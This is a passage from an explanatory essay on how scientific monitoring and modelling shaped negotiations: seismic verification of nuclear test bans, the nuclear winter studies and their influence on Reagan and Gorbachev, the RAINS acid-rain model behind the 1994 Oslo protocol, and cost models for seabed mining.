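Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, thought existing instruments already showed otherwise. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013), he describes a recording he showed Gorbachev in July 1986. In 1979 a group of seismometers in Norway had picked up a 500-ton chemical explosion at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometres away, while waves from a magnitude-5.8 earthquake near the Aleutian Islands were also arriving. The earthquake's waves hid the explosion at low frequencies but were much weaker between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, where the explosion stood out.

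Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel in October 1985 that a private organisation might monitor the Soviet moratorium. They invited three Western groups to a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Only the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, could go ahead without its government's agreement, and by July its seismologists had installed the first of three stations near the test site. Many Politburo members disliked the idea, and when Gorbachev wondered whether to let the project continue, Velikhov told him that the Americans had already arrived.

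During the moratorium, the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to measure, but they could measure ground noise and how well the local rock carried high-frequency waves. This would help seismologists estimate the bias and judge how small an explosion they could detect. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three chemical explosions in Kazakhstan. Two 9-ton charges registered magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, close to the most that Khalturin and his colleagues think a charge of that size can produce in hard rock. A 20-ton charge blew out at the surface and registered only 2.7.

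The political effect was probably larger than the scientific one. After decades of Soviet resistance to foreign inspectors, Americans were running seismometers beside the main Soviet test site. Congressman Edward Markey displayed one of the seismometers in the House of Representatives, which passed a resolution calling for a one-year joint moratorium if the Soviet Union accepted inspections. The project did not change the administration's policy, but von Hippel, who helped arrange it, credits it with removing verification as an insuperable obstacle to a ban.

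### Two explosions that both sides measured

The administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled parallel to the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits more and more of the cable. Instruments at the surface record how fast the working length shrinks, which gives the speed of the shock wave. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers who know the properties of the rock can calculate the yield. The government put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons.

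The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could match CORRTEX's accuracy. At Nevada, the usual seismic waves alone gave yields to within a factor of 1.45, and combining them with two other measurements reduced this to 1.33. American seismologists could expect similar accuracy at Semipalatinsk if they first recorded a few explosions of known yield there. CORRTEX required foreign staff and equipment at the site for every test, could not detect secret tests, and was of little use for enforcing a much lower limit. The choice of instrument therefore affected which treaties seemed practical, and the administration preferred CORRTEX, which could not support a full test ban.

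The two governments found a way to use both methods. In December 1987, the same week Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they agreed to calibrate each other's test sites. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States set off a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union set off one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side measured both explosions from the speed of the shock wave beside the bomb and from seismic waves at distant stations. Seismologists now had a Soviet explosion whose yield Americans had measured for themselves, and they could use it to correct the formula for past tests as well as future ones. If the Soviet government had been hiding a decade of violations, it would have had good reason to refuse the experiment.

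The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with leading to ratification in December 1990. The experiment clearly affected the text, because a new protocol provided for both seismic and shock measurements of large tests. It also answered the senators' objection, since ratification no longer required them to take Soviet yields on trust. But relations between the two countries had improved so much by the time of ratification that the Senate might have accepted weaker evidence, and the Soviet Union had carried out its last test two months before. Better relations also explain why the two governments were willing to run the experiment.

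Hafemeister concluded in *Summing Up*, from working on the ratification of this treaty and two others, that technical questions become much less political if officials present them early. In this case, the governments settled on a limit first and then argued for fourteen years about how to measure it.

### Twenty years of preparation for a full ban

Meanwhile, another group of scientists was designing a system to monitor a ban that governments had not yet negotiated. In July 1973, experts at the Geneva disarmament conference held one of their occasional meetings on seismology. Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such meetings would never produce a working system and proposed a permanent group with a mandate from governments. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) gives a member's account of what followed.

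The conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from countries outside them, including Sweden, India and Egypt. Their task was to specify a network of seismic stations, the communications to link them, and the centres to process the data. They agreed in advance what every station should report and in what format, which the delegations of 1959 had failed to do. Each station would routinely send a short list of measurements, such as the arrival time and size of each wave. If an event looked interesting, other countries could ask for the full recording.

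The group tested its design in three worldwide trials, using mainly natural earthquakes.

| Trial | What the stations and centres did |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Stations sent lists of measurements, mostly over the weather services' telecommunications network |
| 1991 | Stations also sent full recordings, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them |
| 1995–2000 | Stations sent data to a single prototype centre, under a plan for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations |

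In the 1991 trial the experts exchanged about 3 megabytes of data a day. The present system handles about 36 gigabytes.

The trials did not cause governments to negotiate. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) concludes that by the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but governments took almost thirty more years to agree on a ban. The Cold War had to end first. In 1992 Congress attached a testing moratorium to a spending bill, and President George H. W. Bush chose not to veto it just before an election. President Clinton then negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The experts' influence is clearest in the monitoring system, because the diplomats had a design that scientists from rival countries had already tested together.

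### The 1996 treaty and its network

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. It provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 are seismic (50 primary and 120 auxiliary), about as many as the experts proposed in 1958. The others record sound waves in the oceans and the atmosphere or collect radioactive particles and gases, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The network has detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which yielded less than a kiloton.

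Very small tests are still the hardest to identify, as they were in 1962. In 1988 most experts thought that a good network with stations inside the Soviet Union could verify a limit of about 5 kilotons, even against a country determined to cheat. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, they had no convincing evidence that they could distinguish a decoupled test from the many small earthquakes and industrial explosions.

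Industrial explosions were less of a problem than seismologists had feared. Mining and construction companies set off hundreds of blasts of more than a kiloton every year, and by the Semipalatinsk formula these should overwhelm the monitoring network. Khalturin and his colleagues found that detectable blasts were about a hundred times rarer than the formula predicts. One reason is that engineers usually fire a large charge as a series of smaller ones, a fraction of a second apart, which produces a much weaker signal than a single blast.

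The treaty is not in force because it requires ratification by all 44 listed countries with nuclear reactors or research programmes. Garwin (2011), in *The Scientific Roots and Prospects for the CTBTO and the IMS*, counted 153 ratifications, but nine of the required countries were missing. Indonesia ratified in 2012 and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so nine are again missing. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but have no ratification in effect, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

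The United States Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*, notes that opponents repeatedly cited poor verification and doubts that the country could maintain its warheads without testing. The second objection is about what the United States would give up under the ban, and better seismology cannot resolve it. Still, the United States has not tested since September 1992, although the unratified treaty does not guarantee that it will continue to refrain.

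### Did China test in June 2020?

In February 2026 American officials alleged that China had carried out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. China denied this. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's monitoring organisation in Vienna, said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. The organisation later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the network's detection threshold for a test, about 500 tons of TNT, and the data alone could not establish their cause.

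The allegation is consistent with the monitoring record. The Semipalatinsk formula gives a magnitude of about 4.2 for a half-kiloton explosion in hard rock. If a cavity weakens the waves by the maximum factor of about 70, the magnitude falls to about 2.4. A station close enough might record such an event, but analysts would struggle to identify it. Neither a faint signal nor the absence of a clear one can therefore settle whether China conducted a test.

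*Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, an analysis by Rombach and Wirth from a Berlin research institute, treats the allegations against China as unconfirmed. According to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026), the United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegations. American seismologists may learn from it what a decoupled explosion looks like, but it cannot give them a measurement at the other country's test site, as the 1988 experiment did. The 1996 treaty would let its members request an inspection there, but only once it is in force.

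## Did nuclear winter studies change what the superpowers did?

Seismologists could check their formulas against hundreds of real explosions, but scientists studying how nuclear war would affect the climate had to rely on models, because no war had ever burned hundreds of cities at once. In 1983 American and Soviet modellers forecast that smoke from the fires would darken and freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere. The leaders of both superpowers learned of the forecast, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said it had influenced him. But the main proposals behind the arms treaties of 1987 and 1991 were older than the forecast, and neither treaty contains a limit derived from it.

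### From a war to a smoke cloud

The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks warned in 1982 that fires after a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight, but they did not calculate how cold the ground would get. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan made that calculation the following year, in a study known as TTAPS after their initials. In *Nuclear Winter* (1983), an article for the general public, Sagan explained that members of the group had first tried their method on large volcanic eruptions, and that it gave a cooling of a fraction of a degree, in good agreement with measurements.

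The scientific paper, also called *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), covers several possible wars. The main one involved 5,000 megatons, about a third of the explosive power the two countries then held. Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* describes it as 10,400 explosions, with a fifth of the yield aimed at cities and industry. In the model, explosions at ground level threw up dust, but smoke caused most of the cooling. The group estimated the amount of smoke by multiplying four numbers: the area burned, the fuel burned per square metre, the share of that fuel that turns into fine smoke, and the share of the smoke that rain does not immediately wash out. Levi and Rothman list the values in *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review for physicists.

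| | Forests | City centres | Outer cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Fuel burned (kg per m²) | 5 | 100 | 15 |
| Share turned into fine smoke | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Share left after early rain | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smoke (million tonnes) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

In the outer cities, for example, burning 15 kilograms of material on each of 228 billion square metres consumes 3.4 billion tonnes. About 154 million tonnes of that becomes fine smoke, and 115 million remains after the rain. The three columns add up to 210 million tonnes, and the group added smoke from smouldering fires to reach a total of about 225 million.

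All of these numbers were uncertain. Levi and Rothman mention a detailed study that found a 4,100-megaton attack on targets outside cities would burn at most 70,000 square kilometres of forest, a seventh of the TTAPS figure. The data on fuel in cities came from a few surveys of American buildings, and the data on smoke came from laboratory fires and deliberate forest burns.

### From smoke to cold

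Soot absorbs sunlight but lets most of the heat from the ground escape to space, the reverse of what greenhouse gases do. The smoky air therefore warms while the ground beneath it cools. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is

e^(−k × m / cos θ)

where m is the mass of smoke above each square metre, k is the absorption per gram, and θ is the angle of the sun from overhead.

If 150 million tonnes of smoke spread evenly over half the Northern Hemisphere, or about 128 million square kilometres, there would be about 1.2 grams above each square metre. Measurements of how much light smoke blocks mostly fall between 2 and 5 square metres per gram. At 3 square metres per gram, with the sun overhead, only about 3 per cent of direct sunlight would get through (e<sup>−3.6</sup>). With the sun 60 degrees from overhead, the light would pass through twice as much smoke, and less than 0.1 per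 cent would get through.

Because the relation is exponential, modest changes in the inputs have large effects. With k at 2 instead of 3, about 9 per cent of the overhead light gets through. With k at 3 but a third as much smoke, about 30 per cent does, which is closer to a gloomy day than to night.

The TTAPS group calculated that the 5,000-megaton war would reduce light to a few per cent of normal and could lower land temperatures from an average of about 13°C to between −15 and −25°C within weeks. The smoke would cause the sharp drop, and the dust, some of which would stay in the stratosphere for a year or more, would prolong the cold.

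The height of the smoke also matters. In a deliberately crude calculation by Levi and Rothman, the ground starts at 30°C. It cools only to 9°C if the smoke lies below most of the greenhouse gases, because they trap the heat the smoke gives off, but it cools to −39°C if the smoke lies above them.

The TTAPS model was one-dimensional, like several early ozone models, and represented a planet with no oceans. The group knew this was a serious simplification. They estimated that the heat held in sea water would make the temperature drop about 30 per cent smaller in the middle of continents and 70 per cent smaller near coasts.

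The most provocative result was that a thousand warheads totalling only 100 megatons, all exploded over city centres, would cool the land about as sharply as the 5,000-megaton war. Sagan inferred that the effects would rapidly become severe above a rough threshold of 100 million tonnes of smoke. He estimated that 500 to 2,000 warheads could produce that much smoke and argued for cutting the world's arsenals below that number.

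But for the 100-megaton case, the group had doubled the assumed fuel in cities and more than doubled the net share of it that became smoke. According to Levi and Rothman, these and related changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke as the main scenario's assumptions would have. Under the main scenario's assumptions, the 100-megaton war would have produced roughly 15 million tonnes of smoke, far below Sagan's threshold. Although its yield was small, the attack also had to burn the centres of cities that were home to more than 500 million people.

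### How independent were the Soviet results?

Soviet scientists presented their own results in August 1983, four months before the TTAPS paper appeared. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgy Stenchikov of the Academy of Sciences' Computer Centre in Moscow used a three-dimensional model, which follows air around the globe as well as up and down. They also predicted a catastrophe, and Sagan thanked Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmations". If scientists from both superpowers really had reached the same result independently, their governments would have had a strong example of a shared scientific model.

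The Soviet work was much less independent than it looked. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret CIA assessment since released, traced its origins. Aleksandrov was a mathematician whose superiors had moved him into climate research in 1976. On visits to the United States he obtained two versions of an American climate model, which he simplified to run on a Soviet BESM-6 computer. One calculation took 40 hours, and he noted that an American Cray-1 could do a similar one in about eight minutes. The data on smoke and dust probably came from an April 1983 meeting in Massachusetts, where about a hundred scientists reviewed the TTAPS work.

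Aleksandrov and Stenchikov found a drop of about 40°C over the United States, while most other models with more than one dimension gave around 10°C. According to the CIA, the results differed because Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had treated dust as if it absorbed light like soot, and had assumed that the cloud absorbed all the sunlight rather than 50 to 70 per cent. This was equivalent to about 700 million tonnes of smoke, three times the TTAPS figure. Soviet scientists admitted the errors privately but went on announcing the results. Other Soviet researchers were openly critical, including Kirill Kondratyev, a specialist in atmospheric particles, who suggested that Aleksandrov's conclusions went far beyond his limited work.

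The CIA had reason to judge Soviet science harshly, and a footnote in its assessment records that a few Western scientists considered the work original and useful. The assessment also mentions that scientists had proposed running the Soviet and American models on the same inputs, which could have settled the question of the work's quality, but the Soviet side had not taken up the idea. Ozone negotiators later had models compared in this way at Würzburg in 1987, and the results helped them. The CIA thought Moscow was unlikely to agree to joint research because the Soviet public position was that scientists had already proved the theory.

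### The reviews of 1985

In 1985 the United States National Academy of Sciences published a review with a central estimate of 180 million tonnes of smoke and a range of 20 to 650 million. In the simple case above, 20 million tonnes would let through about 60 per cent of the overhead sunlight, and 650 million almost none. The Academy therefore confirmed that the danger was plausible but could not tell governments how likely it was.

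SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, carried out a broader assessment the same year. It examined a war of about 6,000 megatons with more than 12,000 warheads and found that the smoke could seriously disturb the climate. Aleksandrov and other Soviet scientists had attended one of its meetings in Leningrad in 1984, so governments could not dismiss it as the work of one side. It was probably the closest that the two superpowers' scientists came to a shared assessment.

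By then American modellers were also using three-dimensional models, and only some of their results pointed towards milder effects. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory simulated the release of about 150 million tonnes of smoke from five points in North America, Europe and the Soviet Union. In July the land under the smoke cooled by as much as 30 to 35°C, but large areas elsewhere hardly changed during the first weeks. With a tenth of the smoke, only a few places cooled, by a few degrees. A group at Los Alamos found a process that TTAPS had left out, in which sunlight heats the smoke and makes it rise above the rain clouds that would otherwise wash it out. After about three weeks, this left ten times as much smoke in the air in their July simulation and three times as much in their January one.

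### Winter or autumn?

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs*. They forecast much milder cooling than TTAPS had, and journalists began to write about a "nuclear autumn" or "nuclear fall". According to a Retro Report documentary, Thompson told CBS that year that nothing in his simulations made human extinction a real possibility.

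Several differences between the models made the cooling milder. The oceans kept warming the continents, rain from the model's own weather removed smoke, and the cooling was weaker in winter, when there is less sunlight to lose. Smoke also arrives in patches, which let through more light on average than an even layer does. In the simple case above, an even layer lets through 3 per cent of the light. If the same smoke covers only half that area at double the thickness, the other half still gets full sunlight, and the average is about 50 per cent.

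Smoke also gives off some heat, which warms the ground. *Effects of Nuclear War Aerosols*, by Thompson and colleagues, describes an earlier three-dimensional model in which the smoke could neither move nor absorb heat radiation. Even in that model, the cooling of mid-latitude land changed by about 5°C when the smoke was set to scatter a different share of light rather than absorb it.

The change of name from "nuclear winter" to "nuclear autumn" made the dispute sound more important for food supplies than it was. Sagan cited estimates that a drop of 12 to 15°C would wipe out the American wheat and maize harvests, and that a drop of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. Michael MacCracken, one of the scientists whose models gave smaller drops, said that even a nuclear autumn would have huge effects on farming. Frank von Hippel, who had helped to arrange the American seismic stations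 in Kazakhstan, thought much of the public heard only that scientists had exaggerated.

### What the leaders took from it

The theory reached people in power quickly. Congress held several hearings in 1984 and 1985, and Aleksandrov testified at one. In Moscow, Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist behind the Soviet research, said he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff. The work passed from experts to officials through the kind of channels Haas described.

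The best evidence that the studies mattered comes from Gorbachev. In a 1994 interview quoted in a Boston Review essay on his nuclear policy, he recalled taking charge of the Soviet arsenal in 1985 and said, "I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" In 2000 he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

Gorbachev gave both interviews years after the events, when he had an interest in presenting his policy as a response to science and conscience. In the 1994 interview he also said that a thousandth of the accumulated weapons could destroy all life on Earth. If he meant both superpowers' weapons, that is about 15 megatons, far less than even Aleksandrov had claimed would be enough. He seems to have remembered the research's general warning better than its figures, but the warning alone might be enough to influence a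 leader.

In February 1985, President Reagan mentioned nuclear winter and said that many reputable scientists believed a nuclear war would have no victor because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". But he had already declared in April 1982, a year and a half before TTAPS, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), citing the historian Paul Rubinson, reports that Reagan also used the theory to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan to shoot down missiles from space. Sagan rejected that conclusion. Historical research finds that nuclear winter played a real part in the American debate over nuclear weapons and resonated in the Soviet Union too, which is a weaker claim than that it influenced a treaty.

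Reagan's use of the research was typical. Rueter and Kalil (1991), in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, found that "hawks" used it to argue for limited nuclear strikes, newer weapons and missile defence, while "doves" used it to argue for arms control or disarmament. A smaller group in the middle was more flexible. Rueter and Kalil also list several prominent books on nuclear strategy from about 1990 that do not discuss nuclear winter, including the memoir of Caspar Weinberger, who was secretary of defense throughout the dispute.

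Weinberger's department had reported on nuclear winter in March 1985, on the orders of Congress. It accepted that a nuclear war might disturb the climate and concluded that this only strengthened the case for preventing war, which it thought meant keeping the existing policy of deterrence. It strongly rejected the idea that fear of climate effects would itself deter the Soviet Union, and complained that Soviet scientists had merely repeated American analysis.

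The CIA did not expect nuclear winter research alone to change Soviet weapons policy. It thought Soviet leaders found the evidence unconvincing and, more importantly, saw no sign that the United States was changing its own weapons programmes in response. Accepting the theory would also have contradicted Soviet plans for massive early strikes, so officials would probably demand a standard of proof that scientists could not meet. The agency suggested that if it was wrong and Soviet leaders did take nuclear winter seriously, they might start storing about a year's food for survivors, rather than planning for 30 days of fallout. But the forecast dates from three months before Gorbachev came to power, and it describes the thinking of leaders whom he soon replaced.

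### Treaties with other causes

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles of medium range. Reagan proposed its central bargain in November 1981, offering to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its missiles aimed at the region. Talks on long-range weapons opened in 1982, after Reagan had called for equal ceilings at least a third below existing levels, and led to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. Nuclear winter research did not supply either idea, since Reagan had proposed both before anyone published a calculation of nuclear winter, but it could still have made the Soviet side readier to accept them.

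The treaties' numbers also show no sign of the research. The 1991 treaty allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads, or 12,000 in all, six times the upper end of Sagan's estimate of the threshold for nuclear winter. The 1987 treaty led to the destruction of about 2,700 missiles, chosen by range rather than by how much smoke they might cause. Neither treaty has a rule about targeting cities, which a negotiator worried mainly about smoke would have wanted.

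Gorbachev had other reasons to disarm. According to the essay in Boston Review, he wanted to reform the Soviet economy and could not do so while matching American weapons. In 1986, before meeting Reagan in Reykjavik, he warned colleagues that the country would lose a new arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". American Pershing missiles in Western Europe could reach Soviet targets very quickly, and he regarded SDI as a long-term threat. The Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 also showed the leadership how hard it was to deal with radioactive contamination from one accident, and Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, said that it "tore the blindfold from our eyes".

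Von Hippel, who knew several of Gorbachev's scientific advisers, said in the Retro Report documentary that nuclear winter had increased Gorbachev's concern about war. But von Hippel (2026), in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, credits the two leaders and the mass protests in Europe and America for the arms reductions, and does not mention nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the reductions. Most likely, it strengthened a conviction Gorbachev was forming for several reasons and gave opponents of the arms race another argument.

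The forecast may also have changed little because American and Soviet leaders already expected a nuclear war to destroy their countries, so an added risk of famine made little difference to their calculations. The ozone models, by contrast, revealed damage that governments had not known they faced. The famine risk mattered much more to countries that would otherwise have escaped the bombs, but they had no warheads to give up.

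### What scientists still dispute

Research on nuclear winter almost stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. Scouras and colleagues summarise the results. In the model, weapons with a total yield of little more than a megaton cooled the world by about 1.25°C for years and cut rainfall by a tenth. Robock's group also modelled a large war with 150 million tonnes of smoke, the amount in the simple case above. The world cooled by 7 to 8°C, and temperatures were still 4°C below normal after a decade. These global averages include the oceans, so they cannot be compared directly with the TTAPS figure for land, but the cold lasted much longer than anyone had calculated in 1983 because the smoke rose higher and stayed up.

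In 2018 a team at Los Alamos repeated the India–Pakistan case and found no nuclear winter, only modest effects in the first few years. A study by Michael Mills, Toon, Robock and others assumed the same war and used the same climate model, but found global cooling of 1.1°C in the first year, deepening to 1.6°C. The disagreement is therefore about the fires. The Los Alamos team simulated how a fire would spread and how high its smoke would rise, and found that most of the smoke stayed low, where rain removes it. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was not typical of a dense city in India or Pakistan. Such a city would hold more fuel, they argued, and might burn as a firestorm, a single mass fire that draws in wind from all sides and drives smoke into the stratosphere.

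Researchers at Livermore simulated the same war in 2020, also modelling the fires in detail. They found a stronger effect on the climate than the Los Alamos team had, but a shorter one than in the Mills study. A sceptic could suspect either side of bias, since Los Alamos and Livermore are weapons laboratories, and Robock and Toon have campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. Better climate models won't settle the dispute by themselves, because the main uncertainty is how much fuel modern cities contain and how they would burn.

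Congress ordered a new study from the National Academies in its defence act for 2021, and the Academies published it in 2025. The committee found important gaps at every stage, from the fires to the effects on food and society, and recommended organised comparisons of models. In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, whose 21 members are due to report in 2027. Ireland and New Zealand, which have no nuclear weapons, led the proposal, and three nuclear-armed countries, Russia, France and Britain, voted against it.

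## When have negotiators used a computer model to settle the terms?

In the late 1970s, delegates to the United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea used a computer model to decide what companies should pay for minerals from the deep seabed. In 1982, 130 countries voted for the payments, but they never took effect. European governments later used a model called RAINS to negotiate limits on the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain. RAINS calculated figures for these limits by working back from how much acid soils and lakes could bear. Starting from those figures, the governments agreed in 1994 on a separate limit for each country, and the limits took effect in 1998. The superpowers never tried to set a limit on warheads in a similar way, by working back from how much smoke from a nuclear war would be tolerable.

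### The same cut for everybody

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia from power stations, vehicles and farms dissolve in cloud droplets. By the 1980s fish had disappeared from thousands of northern lakes, and conifers in Germany's Black Forest were losing their needles. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) explains that countries could not deal with this alone because the prevailing wind carries Europe's pollution to the north-east, and northern Europe is more sensitive to acid than the south. Some of the worst sources, such as the industrial area around Leipzig, also lay behind the Iron Curtain.

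In 1985 in Helsinki, 21 countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30 per cent by 1993. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did so without an integrated model, one linking emissions, costs and damage. Every party complied. But the target treated every tonne of sulphur the same, whether it would have blown out to sea or landed in a Swedish lake, and critics complained that the cuts had little to do with preventing damage.

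### Working back from a lake

A critical load is the amount of acid that an ecosystem can receive each year without long-term damage. It varies greatly from place to place because soil formed from limestone neutralises far more acid than soil formed from granite. In many places no affordable cut would have brought sulphur down to the critical load by 2000, so the negotiators settled for closing 60 per cent of the gap between the two. If 20 kilograms of sulphur fell on a hectare each year and the critical load was 10, the target was 14.

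To find out whose emissions had to fall, the modellers needed a table of who pollutes whom. A European monitoring programme produced one by using weather records to follow each country's sulphur until it landed. The deposition at any place is then

D = b + a₁E₁ + a₂E₂ + …

where E₁ is the first country's emissions, a₁ is the share of them that lands at that place, and b is the deposition that no country's emissions account for. RAINS combined this table with a cost curve for each country, which listed its possible measures from the cheapest per tonne to the dearest. The program then searched for the set of cuts that met all the deposition targets at the lowest total cost.

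Suppose that sulphur deposition at a lake must fall by 10,000 tonnes a year. Twenty per cent of country A's emissions land there, and A can cut emissions for €400 a tonne. For country B, the figures are 5 per cent and €200. If A acts alone, it must cut 50,000 tonnes (10,000 ÷ 0.2), which costs €20 million. B would have to cut 200,000 tonnes (10,000 ÷ 0.05), which costs €40 million. B's total cost is twice as high, even though each tonne is cheaper to cut, because a smaller share of its sulphur reaches the lake.

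A uniform percentage cut falls in between. If A emits 200,000 tonnes and B emits 400,000, cutting both countries' emissions by one-sixth gives the lake the same relief for about €27 million, split equally. The cheapest plan saves almost €7 million, but A pays €20 million instead of €13 million and B pays nothing. Once the modellers had found the cheapest plan, the delegates still had to persuade A to accept it.

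The calculation gets harder as countries run out of cheap measures. If A can cut only 30,000 tonnes at €400 a tonne and must pay €1,000 for each tonne after that, keeping another tonne out of the lake costs €5,000 in A and €4,000 in B. The cheapest plan is now to cut 30,000 tonnes in A and 80,000 in B, for €28 million. RAINS had to do this calculation for all the countries and all the squares on a map of Europe at once. It could start with a chosen result and look for a scenario that would produce it, whereas the ozone modellers at Würzburg had only calculated the results of scenarios that officials gave them.

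### The limits of 1994

The negotiators had been heading for a uniform cut of 60 per cent. In 1992 they asked the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), the research institute near Vienna that had built RAINS, to analyse a range of alternatives. In one of them, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load fell from 30 per cent in 1990 to 7 per cent. Hordijk and Amann report that this scenario, with minor alterations, became the basis of the protocol that governments signed in Oslo in 1994. The protocol's annex sets these cuts, among others, from 1980 levels:

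| Country | Cut by 2000 | Later cut |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83% | 87% by 2005 |
| Sweden | 80% | None |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 80% by 2010 |
| Poland | 37% | 66% by 2010 |
| Spain | 35% | None |
| Greece | 0% | 4% by 2010 |

The 1985 rule would have required each of these countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. The new limits were strict for countries whose sulphur reached sensitive soils and lax in much of the south. The effect of bargaining is clearest in the deadlines in the last column. Britain and Poland accepted deep cuts but got until 2010 to finish them.

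Hordijk and Amann both led work on RAINS, so they have reason to credit it, and they estimate that it saved several billion euros a year compared with the uniform plan. The protocol's text supports their claim that the model shaped the terms, because such uneven figures are unlikely to have come from splitting differences. The overall fall in emissions also had other causes. Eastern European industry was shrinking and British power stations were switching from coal to gas, so deep cuts cost much less than they would have in 1985. In a chart in their own article, Hordijk and Amann attribute part of the sulphur that Europe avoided to changes in its energy supply. Economic interest could explain why governments would accept a large cut, but it doesn't easily explain why they gave up a uniform percentage, which looked fair and did not put one country's industry at a disadvantage to another's.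 According to Hordijk and Amann, sample calculations gradually persuaded the negotiators.

Scientific organisations in both East and West funded IIASA, and the modellers came from many countries. This helped, because a purely Swedish or Russian model would have met with suspicion. The modellers also went through the input data with each government. An official could learn to use RAINS in a few hours, and it usually produced results within minutes. A government that disliked a result could look for the assumption behind it.

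Some of those assumptions were easy to overlook. Somebody has to choose how many of the ecosystems in a square to protect, even though "critical load" sounds like a sharp natural limit, and protecting the last few can be very expensive. The cheapest plan also depended on forecasts of each country's energy use. The largest omission was human health. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in, and Hordijk and Amann acknowledge that the protocols of the 1990s overlooked this harm, although such particles from all sources were shortening European lives by an estimated nine months on average. If RAINS had included health in 1992, cuts upwind of large cities would have been more valuable in the model, and a different set of national limits would have been the cheapest.

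For the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, IIASA extended RAINS to cover four pollutants and three kinds of damage at once. Its successor, GAINS, also includes greenhouse gases, and IIASA used it to explore emission ceilings for the protocol's 2012 revision.

### A business that did not exist

The countries negotiating rules for seabed mining had no damage to map. In 1965 John Mero estimated that the floor of the Pacific held 1.66 trillion tons of manganese nodules, lumps containing nickel, copper and cobalt. Two years later Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind". *A theoretical analysis of the Law of the Sea negotiation* (Kikugawa 1999) describes how countries then split. Some developing countries wanted an international authority that could mine the seabed itself, while industrial countries wanted little more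 than an office to register claims or issue licences. The Law of the Sea conference agreed on a mixture, in which companies would mine under contract and pay the new International Seabed Authority, which would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise.

It then had to decide how much the companies should pay. A United Nations record of May 1978 lists the figures still undecided, including the annual fee, the charge on metals and the Authority's share of the proceeds. Delegates had no data on what a seabed mine earned, because nobody had ever run one commercially.

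At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), J. D. Nyhart's group had built a model of a deep-sea mine. In *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*, Doelling (1978) describes the model's standard case, which has nearly 200 inputs. In this case, a ship lifts 3 million tons of nodules a year from 18,000 feet of water, 1,750 nautical miles from port. If the user changes the depth, the program redesigns the pipe, pumps and ship, then calculates their cost. In the standard case, the company spends about $560 million before it sells anything. It then spends $100 million a year to earn $258 million, two-thirds of it from nickel.

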